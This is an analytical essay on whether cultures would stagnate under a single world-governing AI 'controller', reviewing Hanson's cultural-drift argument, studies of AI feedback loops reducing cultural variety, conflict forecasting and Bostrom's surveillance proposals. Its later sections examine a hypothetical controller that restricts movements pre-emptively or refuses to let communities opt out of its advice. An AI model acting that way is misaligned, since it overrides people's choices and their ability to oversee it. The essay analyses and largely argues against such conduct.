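Hanson expects predictable change as well as the random change that modelers call drift. He expects people to slip back toward the habits of their forager ancestors, with more leisure, travel and promiscuity and less work, religion and war. His main evidence is the worldwide fall in birth rates, and he suspects that rising mental illness, drug addiction and overregulation have the same cause.

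The premises depend on one another. Low variety would do little harm if norms hardly changed, and neither would fast change if thousands of cultures were changing in different directions and the failures disappeared. A controller that kept the peace would weaken selection further, and it would probably also reduce variety by making travel safer.

### Whether variety and selection have declined

Hanson is right that variety between societies has fallen, and the loss of languages is the clearest sign. But surveys still find large differences between nations in norms about religion, family and authority, more than enough for competition between groups to work. His claim best fits the people who run universities, ministries and large companies. Uniformity among such people has broken down before. Educated men across medieval Western Europe shared a church and a language, and the Reformation then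 divided them within a generation.

The idea that cultures hardly ever die is harder to accept, because languages are losing their last speakers faster than at almost any time on record. Hanson could reply that these peoples are joining the dominant culture because it is large and rich, regardless of how good its norms are, so their disappearance reduces variety without testing those norms. That is a fair reply, but it changes the premise from cultures hardly ever dying to cultures dying for reasons that have little to do with how well their norms work.

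Hanson's picture of the past is also doubtful. He writes that when a peasant culture went wrong, its neighbors quickly replaced it. In New Guinea, where groups died out at close to the highest rates recorded, whole cultures rarely disappeared, and a useful norm would have taken at least 500 years to spread through clans dying out. If selection was always this slow, peace has removed a less effective safeguard than he supposes. Famine and disease were also poor tests of a culture, because both killed people with good norms and bad, as in Ireland after the potato blight of the 1840s.

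Imitation and migration are faster, and both continue. Hanson accepts that people everywhere copy the elite, but he thinks the marks of status they copy no longer have much to do with success. He has a point, because someone who admires a rich country may copy its clothes and university degrees and miss whatever made it rich. Migrants' choices are better evidence of success, since migrants give up a great deal to live under another society's institutions. But they judge those institutions by wages and safety rather than by how many grandchildren they will have.

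### Whether change has lost touch with what works

The world has clearly been changing faster. Hanson also claims that activists push norms in directions unrelated to what works, but he gives little support for this. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* he observes that changes in norms are only moderately predictable and adds, "I find it hard to see them as adaptive." Useful inventions are also hard to predict, so unpredictability is weak evidence that the new norms don't work.

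Some campaigns have followed evidence closely. Smoking was a mark of sophistication in the 1940s. Researchers then showed that it causes lung cancer, campaigners spread the news, and within two generations smokers were going outside to smoke, without any society having to collapse first. Other campaigns have been disastrous, such as Mao's drive to have peasants make steel in backyard furnaces, which took workers away from the harvest and contributed to a famine. China abandoned that policy within a few years, but tens of millions had died by then. To support the premise, Hanson would need to show that disastrous changes now outnumber those that follow evidence, or that people have become slower to reverse them. He may be right about norms whose effects take fifty years to appear, because by then few people remember the alternative.

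### Falling birth rates as evidence

Fertility is Hanson's strongest example. Animals with plenty of food and few enemies usually multiply, while people in the richest and safest societies have too few children to replace themselves. Researchers who study cultural evolution have long used the decline in births as a standard example of culture leading people to have fewer descendants than they could.

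Hanson explains in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?* that low birth rates could have a simpler cause than a breakdown in selection. Habits that once led to large families may no longer do so in new conditions. People still want sex, status and security in old age, but contraception, long education and pensions now let them have these without children. On this account, birth rates would have fallen even if there were still many warring cultures. Hanson thinks both explanations are partly true, and that weaker selection makes these habits slower to adapt.

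The history of France supports the simpler account. French birth rates began their long decline in the late eighteenth century, well before those of neighboring countries. France was at war almost continuously from 1792 to 1815, so peace can hardly have caused the decline. In 1870 it lost a war to the Germans, whose population was growing much faster. Politicians and doctors blamed small families for the country's weakness and campaigned for larger ones, with little success for decades. French norms about family size did not change back, even though the country had dangerous rivals, had suffered defeats and had a public that knew about the problem.

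Hanson projects that the Amish and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, will dominate the world in a few centuries if they keep doubling every twenty years. There are about 400,000 Amish, so they would need a little over fourteen doublings, or nearly 290 years, to equal the present population of the world. Hanson considers this future more likely than any other specific one, but still not very likely. The projection depends on small minorities keeping the same habits once they become a majority, with no outsiders to buy their furniture or run their hospitals. Birth rates could also recover without any group taking over. Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that people from large families tend to have larger families, so the world's population may not stop growing as early as officially projected.

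Hanson also expects innovation to stop as the population shrinks, partly on the basis of a model by the economist Charles Jones. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written by a sympathetic interviewer, calls this the weakest part of the argument. Jones said his results were not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson doubt that science still depends so heavily on population size when universities and laboratories organize it, and Boyd said he would worry more about a population of 100,000 than one of several billion. Hanson answers that Boyd doesn't know the relevant economics, but he accepts that machines could replace the missing researchers if human-level AI became cheap soon enough. A world with a controller would already have such machines, so this worry hardly applies to it. Its norms could still drift, among the AI systems as well as the people.

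### Whether "adaptive" means good

A norm is adaptive, in Hanson's sense, if the people who hold it leave descendants who go on holding it, whether or not it is kind or fair. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd studied the Turkana, herders in northern Kenya who raid other peoples for cattle in parties that average 315 men. Turkana communities punish warriors who hold back and treat raids on other Turkana as a disgrace. These norms let about a million people cooperate, but about half of all deaths among Turkana men come from raids between peoples. Selection through war may also have favored gentler institutions such as democracy. Democracies have tended to win their wars, which could be one reason they spread over the past two centuries.

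Whether a norm is adaptive also depends on whether one is counting people or ideas. Catholic priests in the Latin church have been officially celibate for about nine centuries, and the norm has lasted because the church recruits other people's sons. The Shakers, an American sect that also forbade sex, similarly relied on converts and adopted children. They had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have a handful now. Celibacy reduced the number of descendants equally in both cases, and the two groups fared differently because of recruitment.

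*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks whose problem this is. It argues that if the Amish replace today's liberal societies, selection is working as it should, and humanity will still exist. Everything Hanson says he would regret losing, such as open inquiry and liberal norms, is something his own culture values. Hanson replied that this is his point. People who loved Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its replacement by Christian culture, and people who love the present one should want it to last. He added that the fall of a worldwide culture would do widespread damage.

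This makes his argument more modest and more convincing. A culture with no future members can't protect anything it cares about, even though being adaptive isn't a virtue. So people have a reason to change some of their norms to keep others, and they may reasonably disagree about which to give up. This doesn't mean they should welcome whatever competition produces. Someone who thinks everyone's welfare counts equally might prefer less competition between groups if groups that favor their own tend to win.

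Hanson mentions reviving poverty, war and disease as a way to strengthen selection, but he notes the "obviously severe costs" and does not recommend war. He thinks dividing the world into many insular groups would also help, but would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* examines gentler methods and finds most of them impractical. For example, governments could support unusual communities, but children raised in them would join the majority unless the communities were very closed, and voters dislike paying for what they regard as cults.

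A controller could at least avoid making things worse. It could keep cultures from starving or fighting, but it would have to let them shrink when their children leave and let others grow by having children or winning converts, even if its makers disliked the world that resulted after two hundred years. Many people who would accept that in principle would find it hard to watch their own culture shrink.

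### The Hundred Schools and the Warring States

War may also have helped cultures by keeping any one power from deciding what everyone should think. MacAskill compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, when Confucians, Daoists, Legalists and others competed to shape Chinese philosophy. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, points out that historians also call this era the Warring States period. Renaissance Italy also combined rich argument with constant fighting among small states, as perhaps did India in the time of Kautilya, a writer on statecraft. Schliesser concludes that "the absence of empire is beneficial to value pluralism".

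He is careful not to credit war itself, and names possible sources of pluralism that don't require it. The sociologist Max Weber traced it to the division of labor, because a judge, a scientist and a priest come to live by different standards. Plato and the medieval philosopher al-Farabi thought it came from the variety of human desires, which flourishes in democracies where people speak freely and don't all receive the same education.

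Three examples are few, and counterexamples are easy to find. The Roman Empire at its most peaceful contained hundreds of cults and several schools of philosophy, while Europe's wars of religion led many rulers to impose one church on their subjects. The Chinese case is still instructive because it ended with one ruler bringing both peace and censorship. In 221 BCE the state of Qin defeated its last rival, and according to tradition its emperor ordered the burning of the other schools' books eight years later.

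Until then, the number of courts had probably protected the philosophers more than the battles between those courts had. Confucius and Mencius traveled from one state to another in search of a ruler who would listen, and a thinker whom one ruler rejected could try the next. A controller could keep that arrangement by leaving many governments, churches and universities with their own money and the right to take in people whom others had driven out. The rulers' motive would be harder to replace. They listened to strangers with odd ideas partly because they feared being conquered, and a government with nothing to fear from its neighbors can ignore ideas it doesn't already accept.

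## How AI systems already affect cultural change

A controller could slow cultural change without forbidding anything, by answering questions. Suppose a young woman in a village wants a wedding unlike her mother's. Her grandmother would have argued with her aunts, borrowed an idea from a cousin in the next valley or made something up. The young woman instead asks an AI, which gives her a sensible answer based on the weddings in its records. If everyone in the valley does the same, their weddings may become more alike and change less.

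Many people already use AI systems for advice, teaching and translation, so researchers can start to look for effects on cultural change. So far, researchers have produced more models and simulations than observations of real people.

### The feedback loop

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from what people write and from how people rate the models' answers. People adopt some of the models' words and opinions, and developers then train the next models on what those people write. A belief can pass between people and models many times this way.

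There is good evidence that models influence people, and they can weaken fixed beliefs as well as strengthen them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites two studies. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their own views. Costello and colleagues found that short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, for at least two months.

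There is less evidence about the whole loop. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) begins with a mathematical model in which people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes observations and tells the AI what they believe, and the AI combines these beliefs and tells everyone the result. People treat the result as independent evidence, though it partly consists of what they told the AI earlier. They therefore count their own opinions twice and become too confident, and the AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs.

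The outcome depends on whether (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below or above 1. Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25. Only a quarter of the confidence that people pass to the AI comes back to them each time, so the feedback fades and the group eventually finds the right answer. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, and the confidence that comes back is four times what went in. Confidence then grows much faster than new evidence arrives, and the group settles on whatever its first few observations happened to suggest.

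Even a controller with billions of users may not pass this threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, which could cancel the effect of size. The loop also depends on the AI mistaking its own influence for people's independent opinions. A capable controller might avoid this by keeping records of its conversations, estimating how much of a person's opinion came from itself, and discounting that part. Current training methods mostly treat people's ratings as if the AI had never influenced them.

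The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small OpenAI model play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on four topics such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy, presented to the others as an expert, read all their opinions and announced a summary, and the others revised their views. On all four topics, opinions bunched near one end of the scale. This shows that the loop can work as the mathematics suggests. However, the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the expert, and real people may be more stubborn.

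### What ChatGPT's users wrote about

For evidence from real people, Qiu and colleagues started with 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come from automated use. They extracted the concepts in people's messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. Their main test used the 2.5 percent of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

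Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using the older GPT-3.5. At times, the website switched to a newer version of the same model, trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three switches that the researchers could examine. They also followed the most active 1 percent of users, to check that the switches had not simply attracted different people. The estimated effect was negative on all six measures of diversity, but statistically significant on only two.

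The timing fits the feedback loop, but a new chatbot version differs from the old one in many ways, and the researchers say they don't know why the drops occurred. They also measured only what people typed to a chatbot, which is a small part of anyone's culture. Someone who asks ChatGPT only about her taxes may still discuss religion with her family every week. A better test would randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and track their opinions for years. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI companies are best placed to run one.

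### An assistant that remembers who you were

A personal AI assistant that knows someone well could also hold that person back. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated 1,000 people who each had an assistant. Living conditions kept changing, and so did the values that suited those conditions. People learned from the conditions, copied their acquaintances and sometimes experimented. They also drifted back toward their assistant's picture of them, which was always slightly out of date.

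For one person and one assistant, in steadily changing conditions, the delay before the person's values catch up is

(α + λ) / (λw)

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly it updates its picture of the person, and w is how quickly the person learns from life. The simulations mostly set w at 0.05 and the other two at 0.1. A person with no assistant would then be 20 steps behind the times, and a person with one would be 40 steps behind. If the assistant also supplied half of what the person knew about the world, the delay would grow to 90 steps. An assistant that updated its picture almost instantly would add hardly any delay.

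So far the model has assumed that people don't influence the conditions they live in. But laws and customs partly follow what people want, so an extended version lets institutions move toward the population's average values. Assistants that slow change in people then also slow change in institutions, which gives people less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation". In this model, assistants slow social change but never stop it. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people learn from experience, a society without assistants changes at half the speed of the outside pressure. With assistants at the usual settings, it changes at a third of the speed of that pressure, and with assistants whose pull is four times as strong, at a sixth.

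The simulation has no deaths or births, so Tomašev and colleagues limit their conclusions to changes within a generation. This limit matters for a controller that lasts for centuries, because young people with new views might make up for much of the delay, unless their assistants had learned from their parents what to expect.

The model also assumes that new conditions always call for better values. The researchers acknowledge that if a society were turning toward persecution, an assistant that reminded people of their old values might protect them. They propose that the assistant relax its pull and update faster whenever a person falls behind. This remedy has the same weakness, because it requires a judgment about what the person's values ought to be. A controller that used it would be deciding which way morality should change.

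### Help that replaces the learner

AI's effect on a culture may depend on how people use it. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who use AI as a complement, asking for suggestions but doing the work themselves, from people who use it as a substitute, letting it do most of the work. The paper adapts Henrich's model of lost skills in Tasmania by assuming that AI brings the typical copy closer to the original but also makes copies more alike.

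In one comparison, complementary use reduced the typical shortfall by 20 percent and the variation between learners by 5 percent, while substitution halved both. The table applies these percentages to a made-up skill whose typical shortfall is seven times β, Henrich's measure of variation. It shows learners' results relative to those of the person they copied, in units of β.

| | Average learner | Best learner among 1,000 | Best learner among 300 |
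|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | −6.4 | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| AI as a complement | −5.1 | +1.5 | +0.4 |
| AI as a substitute | −3.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |

The average learner does best with substitution, so most people would choose it. But the best learner sets the standard for the next generation, and in a population of 1,000 that standard rises most slowly with substitution. In a valley of 300 people, the skill would decline without AI. Even substitution slows that decline, and complementary use reverses it. An AI teacher could therefore greatly help a small tradition even if it would slow the progress of a large one.

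In the researchers' simulation, the population that used AI as a substitute did better at first, but the one that used it as a complement overtook it after 18 generations. When people could copy anyone who was doing better, however, substitution always took over, because it has an immediate advantage and harms everyone only later.

This result changed when Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated people into three groups and had 85 percent of encounters take place within a group. Complementary use survived long enough for its group to pull ahead, and the other groups then copied it. This is cultural group selection by imitation, but it required strong boundaries between groups. In a set of 100 runs with other settings, complementary use spread only when people learned from their own group more than about 90 percent of the time. Few people with a phone would meet that condition, though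 the Hutterites might.

The percentages in this model are assumptions. In experiments on writing and brainstorming, AI help has tended to make people's work more alike, which supports the direction of those assumptions. Nobody has measured the effect over generations, however, and the model leaves out the possibility that people with AI will try more things in the same time.

### Pictures that turn into lighthouses

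*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) shows what can happen when AI systems work only from each other's output, with no people involved. One AI model drew a picture from a written prompt, another described the picture, and the first drew a new one from the description. The researchers repeated this cycle 100 times in each of 700 runs, using 100 varied prompts and seven settings for how random the descriptions were.

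One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents. The pictures changed to people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room with nobody in it. Other runs ended in stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 endings into 12 motifs, which they called "visual elevator music". The number of motifs depends on the sorting method, and treating each setting separately gave roughly 15 to 20 groups. But more randomness didn't change the set of endings, and other combinations of models also drifted toward stock images.

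The model that wrote the descriptions accounted for 13.6 percent of the variation in how much the content changed from one round to the next, compared with 0.2 percent for the model that drew the pictures. Anything the description left out was lost, much as respect for elders was lost when officials drew up lists of Malawian dances. A controller that summarized and translated for everyone would have the same role as the describing model.

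Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that in runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures settled after about 100 and sometimes jumped to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. Counting changes alone would show some activity, but these jumps only replaced one cliché with another.

Stories drift in a similar way when people pass them on. In Frederic Bartlett's experiments in the early twentieth century, people retold a story from memory, one after another, and it drifted toward what they already found familiar. But villagers who pass on a story also hear other stories, and listeners may complain that they preferred an earlier version. The two AI models had nothing else to learn from, and nobody had asked them to be original. Their training also didn't change during the experiment, so the experiment tests a different loop from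 the one that Qiu and colleagues describe.

### New ideas from machines

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that some commentators took it for a mistake, and the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game. It had improved by playing millions of games against itself, so it was not limited to copying people. According to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), there is evidence that people have since become significantly better at Go.

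Their own experiment tested whether people would keep a machine's discovery once the machine was gone. They paid 1,155 people to find paths through networks in which each move won or lost points. The best strategy, which people tend to avoid, was to accept early losses to reach moves worth 400 points. Each population had five generations of eight players, and players in later generations chose someone from the previous generation to learn from. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In another fifteen, three of the eight players in the first generation were programs that had trained on 1,000 networks.

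Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy. In the mixed populations, people learned it from the machines, and nine of these fifteen populations still used it in the last generation, long after the machines had left. In each generation without machines, roughly 30 to 50 percent of the people in mixed populations understood the strategy well enough to explain it in writing.

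Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine can change a culture permanently if its discovery is hard for people to make, easy to learn and visibly better. They designed the task to meet all three conditions. An earlier experiment, *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, found that an algorithm improved people's performance only temporarily, partly because people copied it less often than they copied equally successful humans. In the newer experiment, players didn't know which of their teachers were machines.

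The discovery also reduced variety. By the last generation, every player in the mixed populations had learned through a chain that began with a machine. This does no harm in a game with one best strategy, but if people chose their marriage customs in the same way, by copying whoever had the highest score, one clever new custom could eliminate all the others.

Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that a loss of variety can come before a burst of new ideas. AI translates specialized knowledge into a common form, which makes each field more uniform but lets ideas move between fields. For example, a team working on Alzheimer's disease might notice that an AI-suggested compound shares a part with one that an AI suggested for cancer, and combine the two. Diversity would fall at first, and novelty would rise later only if people actively select and rearrange what AI gives them instead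 of merely accepting it.

The theory makes predictions but has no data of its own. Ghafouri says it would be wrong if novelty fell and never recovered, or if novelty rose from the start. It would take decades to distinguish a permanent fall from a slow recovery. The theory also concerns new combinations, and a world full of them could still have lost most of the culture it started with.

### Small languages

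AI could help preserve some of the languages that roads and schools endanger. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, asked the public to record themselves reading Māori phrases and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build a system that transcribes Māori, which makes decades of interviews with native speakers much easier to search and teach from. Te Hiku kept control of the recordings, so Māori people decide what others may do with them.

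Machine translation might help even more. If it were good enough for a nurse or an engineer to work in any language, parents would have less reason to raise their children in a dominant one. A controller able to prevent wars could surely provide this for every language with enough recorded speech.

However, it matters where an AI learned the language. For many small languages, the longest available text is a translation of the Bible, so a model trained on it might teach children to speak the way missionaries wrote. If people used a language mainly to speak to a machine, the language would also depend on that machine. The Māori project doesn't have this problem as long as families use the recordings to learn to speak to one another.

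### From several companies to one controller

People today can choose among several AI systems or use none, and companies that compete for users have some reason to make their systems different. A single controller might remove both that choice and that incentive. Giving each country its own AI may protect diversity only for a while. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Culture* (Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues, 2024) compared national with global AI in simulations and found that less globalized AI can promote diversity in the short run but risks eliminating it in the long run. The danger was greater when people and AI were less grounded in each other's beliefs. One possible reason for the long-run loss is that a national AI makes its own country more uniform. The world would then have a few large blocs with little variety inside them, and if the differences between the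 blocs broke down, as they did in some versions of Axelrod's model, nothing would be left to replace them.

Having several systems also helps less if they learn from one another. Tomašev and colleagues simulated two people who never met but whose assistants trained on each other's output. When the assistants learned much faster from each other than from their users, they became more like each other than like their users.

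The closest thing to a controller in this research is another version of the same model, in which developers give every assistant the same fixed values. Suppose two groups live in conditions that suit opposite values, +1 and −1, and the developers choose the neutral value of 0. If the assistants give equal weight to the user and the developers, and the other settings stay as before, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5. Half the difference between them disappears, although they have no contact and nobody has told either group to change. The other half lasts as long as their conditions differ and each group keeps learning from its own.

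AI companies revise the values they give their systems, and different companies choose different ones. A controller that kept checking itself against a stored original would apply one set of values everywhere, permanently. Even if those values covered only peace, an adviser that people ask about weddings would have to answer somehow, and its answer would come from its training, even if its makers never considered the subject. A controller could avoid this by guarding the peace and leaving advice to others. It could also refer the young woman in the village to her aunts.

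AI's effects on culture would be harder to detect under one controller. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that as AI gets better at measuring a culture, it gets worse at predicting where the culture will go, because the same systems increasingly act within it. Researchers can still compare people who use a particular AI with people who don't. If one system advised everyone from childhood, this comparison would be impossible, and a slow loss of variety would look like people agreeing. To tell the two apart, some communities would have to agree to live without the controller's advice for a generation or more, and the controller would have to let them.

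## Whether keeping the peace requires restraining cultures

A controller might refuse to let any community live without its advice, on the grounds that people it cannot hear could be preparing for war. The same fear could lead it to restrict new churches and parties long before any of them did harm. If the fear is justified, cultures under a controller will fossilize even if it wishes them well. The case for this conclusion can be reconstructed from worries that usually appear separately, in writing about extremism, surveillance and world government:

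1. The controller must prevent large conflicts.
2. Some cultural changes make large conflicts likelier.
3. The controller cannot tell in advance which changes these are.
4. It must therefore restrain cultural change early and widely.
5. A culture restrained in this way is preserved, not living.

The first premise is part of the definition of a controller, but it could mean either keeping the risk of war very low or allowing no risk at all. Allowing no risk would justify almost any restriction, since nobody can prove that a new hymn will never contribute to a war. The other premises therefore matter only for a controller that accepts small risks.

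### Movements that turned violent

The second premise is true of at least a few movements. In the 1840s Hong Xiuquan, who had repeatedly failed China's civil service examinations, came to believe that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers smashed idols, armed themselves and in 1851 proclaimed the Taiping Heavenly Kingdom. The war that followed lasted until 1864, and most estimates put the deaths at twenty million or more.

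Such cases are extremely rare. Bromley and Melton's *Violence and Religion in Perspective* lists six main episodes of collective violence involving new religions in the second half of the twentieth century, from the Manson Family murders of 1969 to the Heaven's Gate suicides of 1997. Even with several lesser cases added, the groups involved make up "a tiny proportion" of the more than 2,000 religious groups in the United States alone. Most of the dead were members of the movements. Only Aum Shinrikyo, which had begun as a peaceful meditation group, attacked strangers on a large scale, releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of the six episodes came close to starting a war. Violence against minority religions has been more common than violence by them, according to the encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements*.

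Political movements have a similar record. Students for a Democratic Society, an American organization of the 1960s, had tens of thousands of members. The Weather Underground, which grew out of it and bombed government buildings, had a few hundred.

One movement can also produce both outcomes. In 1534 Anabaptists, Protestants who baptized only adults, took over the German city of Münster, drove out people who refused baptism and executed dissenters. This gave good evidence to rulers who already thought Anabaptists were dangerous. But the Hutterites, who refuse to bear arms, had already formed within the same movement, and the Mennonites and the Amish also descend from it. A controller that stamped out Anabaptism in 1535 would have eliminated some of the most peaceful cultures of the next five centuries.

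### How well conflict can be forecast

Forecasters are best at predicting where existing wars will continue. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University develop the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which issues monthly forecasts up to three years ahead. VIEWS forecast the most battle deaths in 2026 in Ukraine, Palestine and Israel, Sudan, Pakistan and Nigeria, all of which already had armed conflicts. Past conflict is a good predictor because conflicts tend to recur and to cluster in space, one of the lessons in PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War Can Be Partially Lifted*.

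Forecasting conflict deaths gets harder as the forecast gets more precise. In the year to July 2025, 77 countries, about 40 percent of the total, had at least one conflict death, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). Schincariol (2026), in *The geometry of conflict*, divided Africa and the Middle East into squares about 55 kilometers across, and only 0.2 percent of his observations had any deaths. His model finds patterns since 1989 that resemble the recent pattern of deaths in an area, and bases its forecast on what followed them. It was more accurate overall than VIEWS. On the Kenya–Somalia border in the first half of 2023, 7 squares had more than seven deaths; VIEWS predicted 19 such squares and his model predicted 8. But the model starts from places where people have died in the previous twelve months, so it can't warn of a movement that has not yet hurt anyone.

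Researchers call outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem", according to The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023). Sudden changes are hard to predict even in a war zone. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) describes a model that predicted continued fighting in parts of northeastern Nigeria in 2015, where an army offensive then drove back the Islamist group Boko Haram. The paper notes that the long-term risk there had been real. A controller would face the same ambiguity, because if a movement with a one-in-three chance of turning violent stayed peaceful, as it usually would, nobody could say afterwards whether the warning had been a mistake.

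AI forecasting has improved quickly. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the American policy group SCSP, found that no AI system could yet reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. On February 19, 2026, an AI system called VICO gave an 89 percent chance that the United States would strike Iran by March 31. VICO's *Notes on Iran* reports that the betting market Polymarket gave 63.5 percent that day. The strike came on February 28, as Bedő (2026) reports in *Hány menekült jön, hol lesz háború?*. A forecaster's own account of one success doesn't establish how often it is right. Governments also move ships and aircraft before a strike, but a congregation that will take up arms in fifteen years may be doing nothing unusual now.

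Forecasters can also fail by predicting danger when they lack information. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.3-70B, an older language model, could predict if conflicts would escalate. Relying on its training alone, the model predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven countries with thin coverage, and it was right in 53. Current models have far more knowledge, but a controller with the same tendency would put the heaviest restraints on the peoples it had the least information about.

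A controller could see far more than any of these systems, including private messages and purchases of chemicals. The third premise might still hold, because some of the events that decide the outcome have not happened yet. Cimino (2002), in *Violence and new religions*, reports the sociologist David Bromley's view that objective measures are a poor guide to violence in new religions, because the violence depends partly on whether a group believes outsiders are attacking it. The controller would be one of those outsiders, so its forecast would have to account for its own behavior.

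### Ten violent movements in ten thousand

Rare events are hard to predict usefully, even with an excellent detector. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) tested conflict forecasting in five countries at war, where deaths rose by more than 30 percent in about one in five two-week periods. A forecaster who always predicted escalation there would be right 21 percent of the time. New movements turn violent much less often than that.

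Suppose 10,000 new movements appear in a generation and 10 of them will turn violent. The controller's detector catches 99 percent of the violent ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest.

| | Will turn violent | Will stay peaceful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.9 | 499.5 | 509.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.1 | 9,490.5 | 9,490.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The detector misses almost no movements that turn violent, but a movement it flags has only a 1.9 percent chance of turning violent. For half of its flags to be correct, the share of harmless movements it flags would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

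The controller would probably check each movement more than once, so the fourth premise may still hold even though a single check would leave about 95 percent of movements alone in this invented example. If it checked every year and its mistakes were independent from year to year, 64 percent of harmless movements would have at least one false alarm within twenty years. Founders would also learn what sets off the detector and avoid it, so the controller would influence movements that it never flagged.

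The controller could respond to a flag by investigating instead of restricting. If the investigation were as accurate as the first test and its mistakes were unrelated to that test's, about 35 movements would remain under suspicion, and nearly 10 of them would turn violent. In practice the mistakes would often be related, because a secretive leader or an alarming scripture could cause the same mistake in both.

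### Why a strong controller can usually wait

Poor forecasts justify early restraint only if waiting is dangerous. Let p be the chance that a flagged movement will turn violent, D the extra harm that results from waiting until it takes up arms, and C the harm done by restricting it early. If early restriction always worked, it would be worthwhile only when

p × D > C

With p at 1.9 percent, D has to be more than 51 times as large as C.

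For past governments, D was often enormous. Hong had perhaps twenty thousand followers when his war with the Qing dynasty began. Two years later they captured Nanjing, and the government needed eleven years to take it back. The dynasty was so weak that it had reason to fear Hong's preaching. A controller could have confiscated his followers' first spears and let him go on preaching, because no army he raised could have threatened it.

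The main reply to the fourth premise is that a controller strong enough to stop violence when it begins can act on weapons and attacks instead of beliefs. If it waited for an attack, the first victims might die before help arrived. But police accept that risk when they leave angry people alone until they break the law, and a controller would respond much faster.

### When waiting is unsafe

The reply assumes that the first attack will be small. Bostrom asks in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* what would happen if technology made mass destruction easy. In one of his scenarios, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In another, five people with modest skills and a year of work can make a germ that kills billions. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which today would mean over 8,000 people. A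 weapon might be first used within hours or days of its discovery.

Here D is so large that even a very small p could justify drastic action. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, a frightened public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions detaining anyone more than 1 percent likely to attempt such an attack. He does not recommend either policy. The detector in the example would meet both standards. It flags about 50 harmless movements for each violent one, so a flagged movement has a 1.9 percent chance of being violent.

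Yet Bostrom's argument gives little support to restraining beliefs. He estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, and if one person is enough, 4,000 are nearly as dangerous as 8,000. Suppressing half of all violent doctrines would therefore do cultures great harm and leave most of the danger. Bostrom instead favors policing that can catch anyone who starts to prepare an attack, whatever that person believes.

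Such policing could still restrain cultures. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI classifies their hand movements and sends anything suspicious to a human officer. The system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of the world's income. He warns that people who feel permanently on the record might become "blandly conventional". Many new customs begin among a few friends who would be embarrassed to be overheard, so constant observation could discourage change even without bans. Bans on materials could also end some traditions. If glass were banned as a bomb ingredient, even a peaceful village of glassblowers would lose its craft.

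Bostrom considers it an open question whether the world is vulnerable in this way. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want a global catastrophe, but this objection is weaker than it sounds, since a few people might be enough to cause one. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable. Protective technology is a better reason for hope. If a controller could detect a new germ and make a vaccine within days, it could watch everyone's kitchen less closely. Bostrom also suggests building the surveillance system but leaving most of it unused until an emergency, though he admits that its existence would make oppression more likely.

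### When restriction causes the violence

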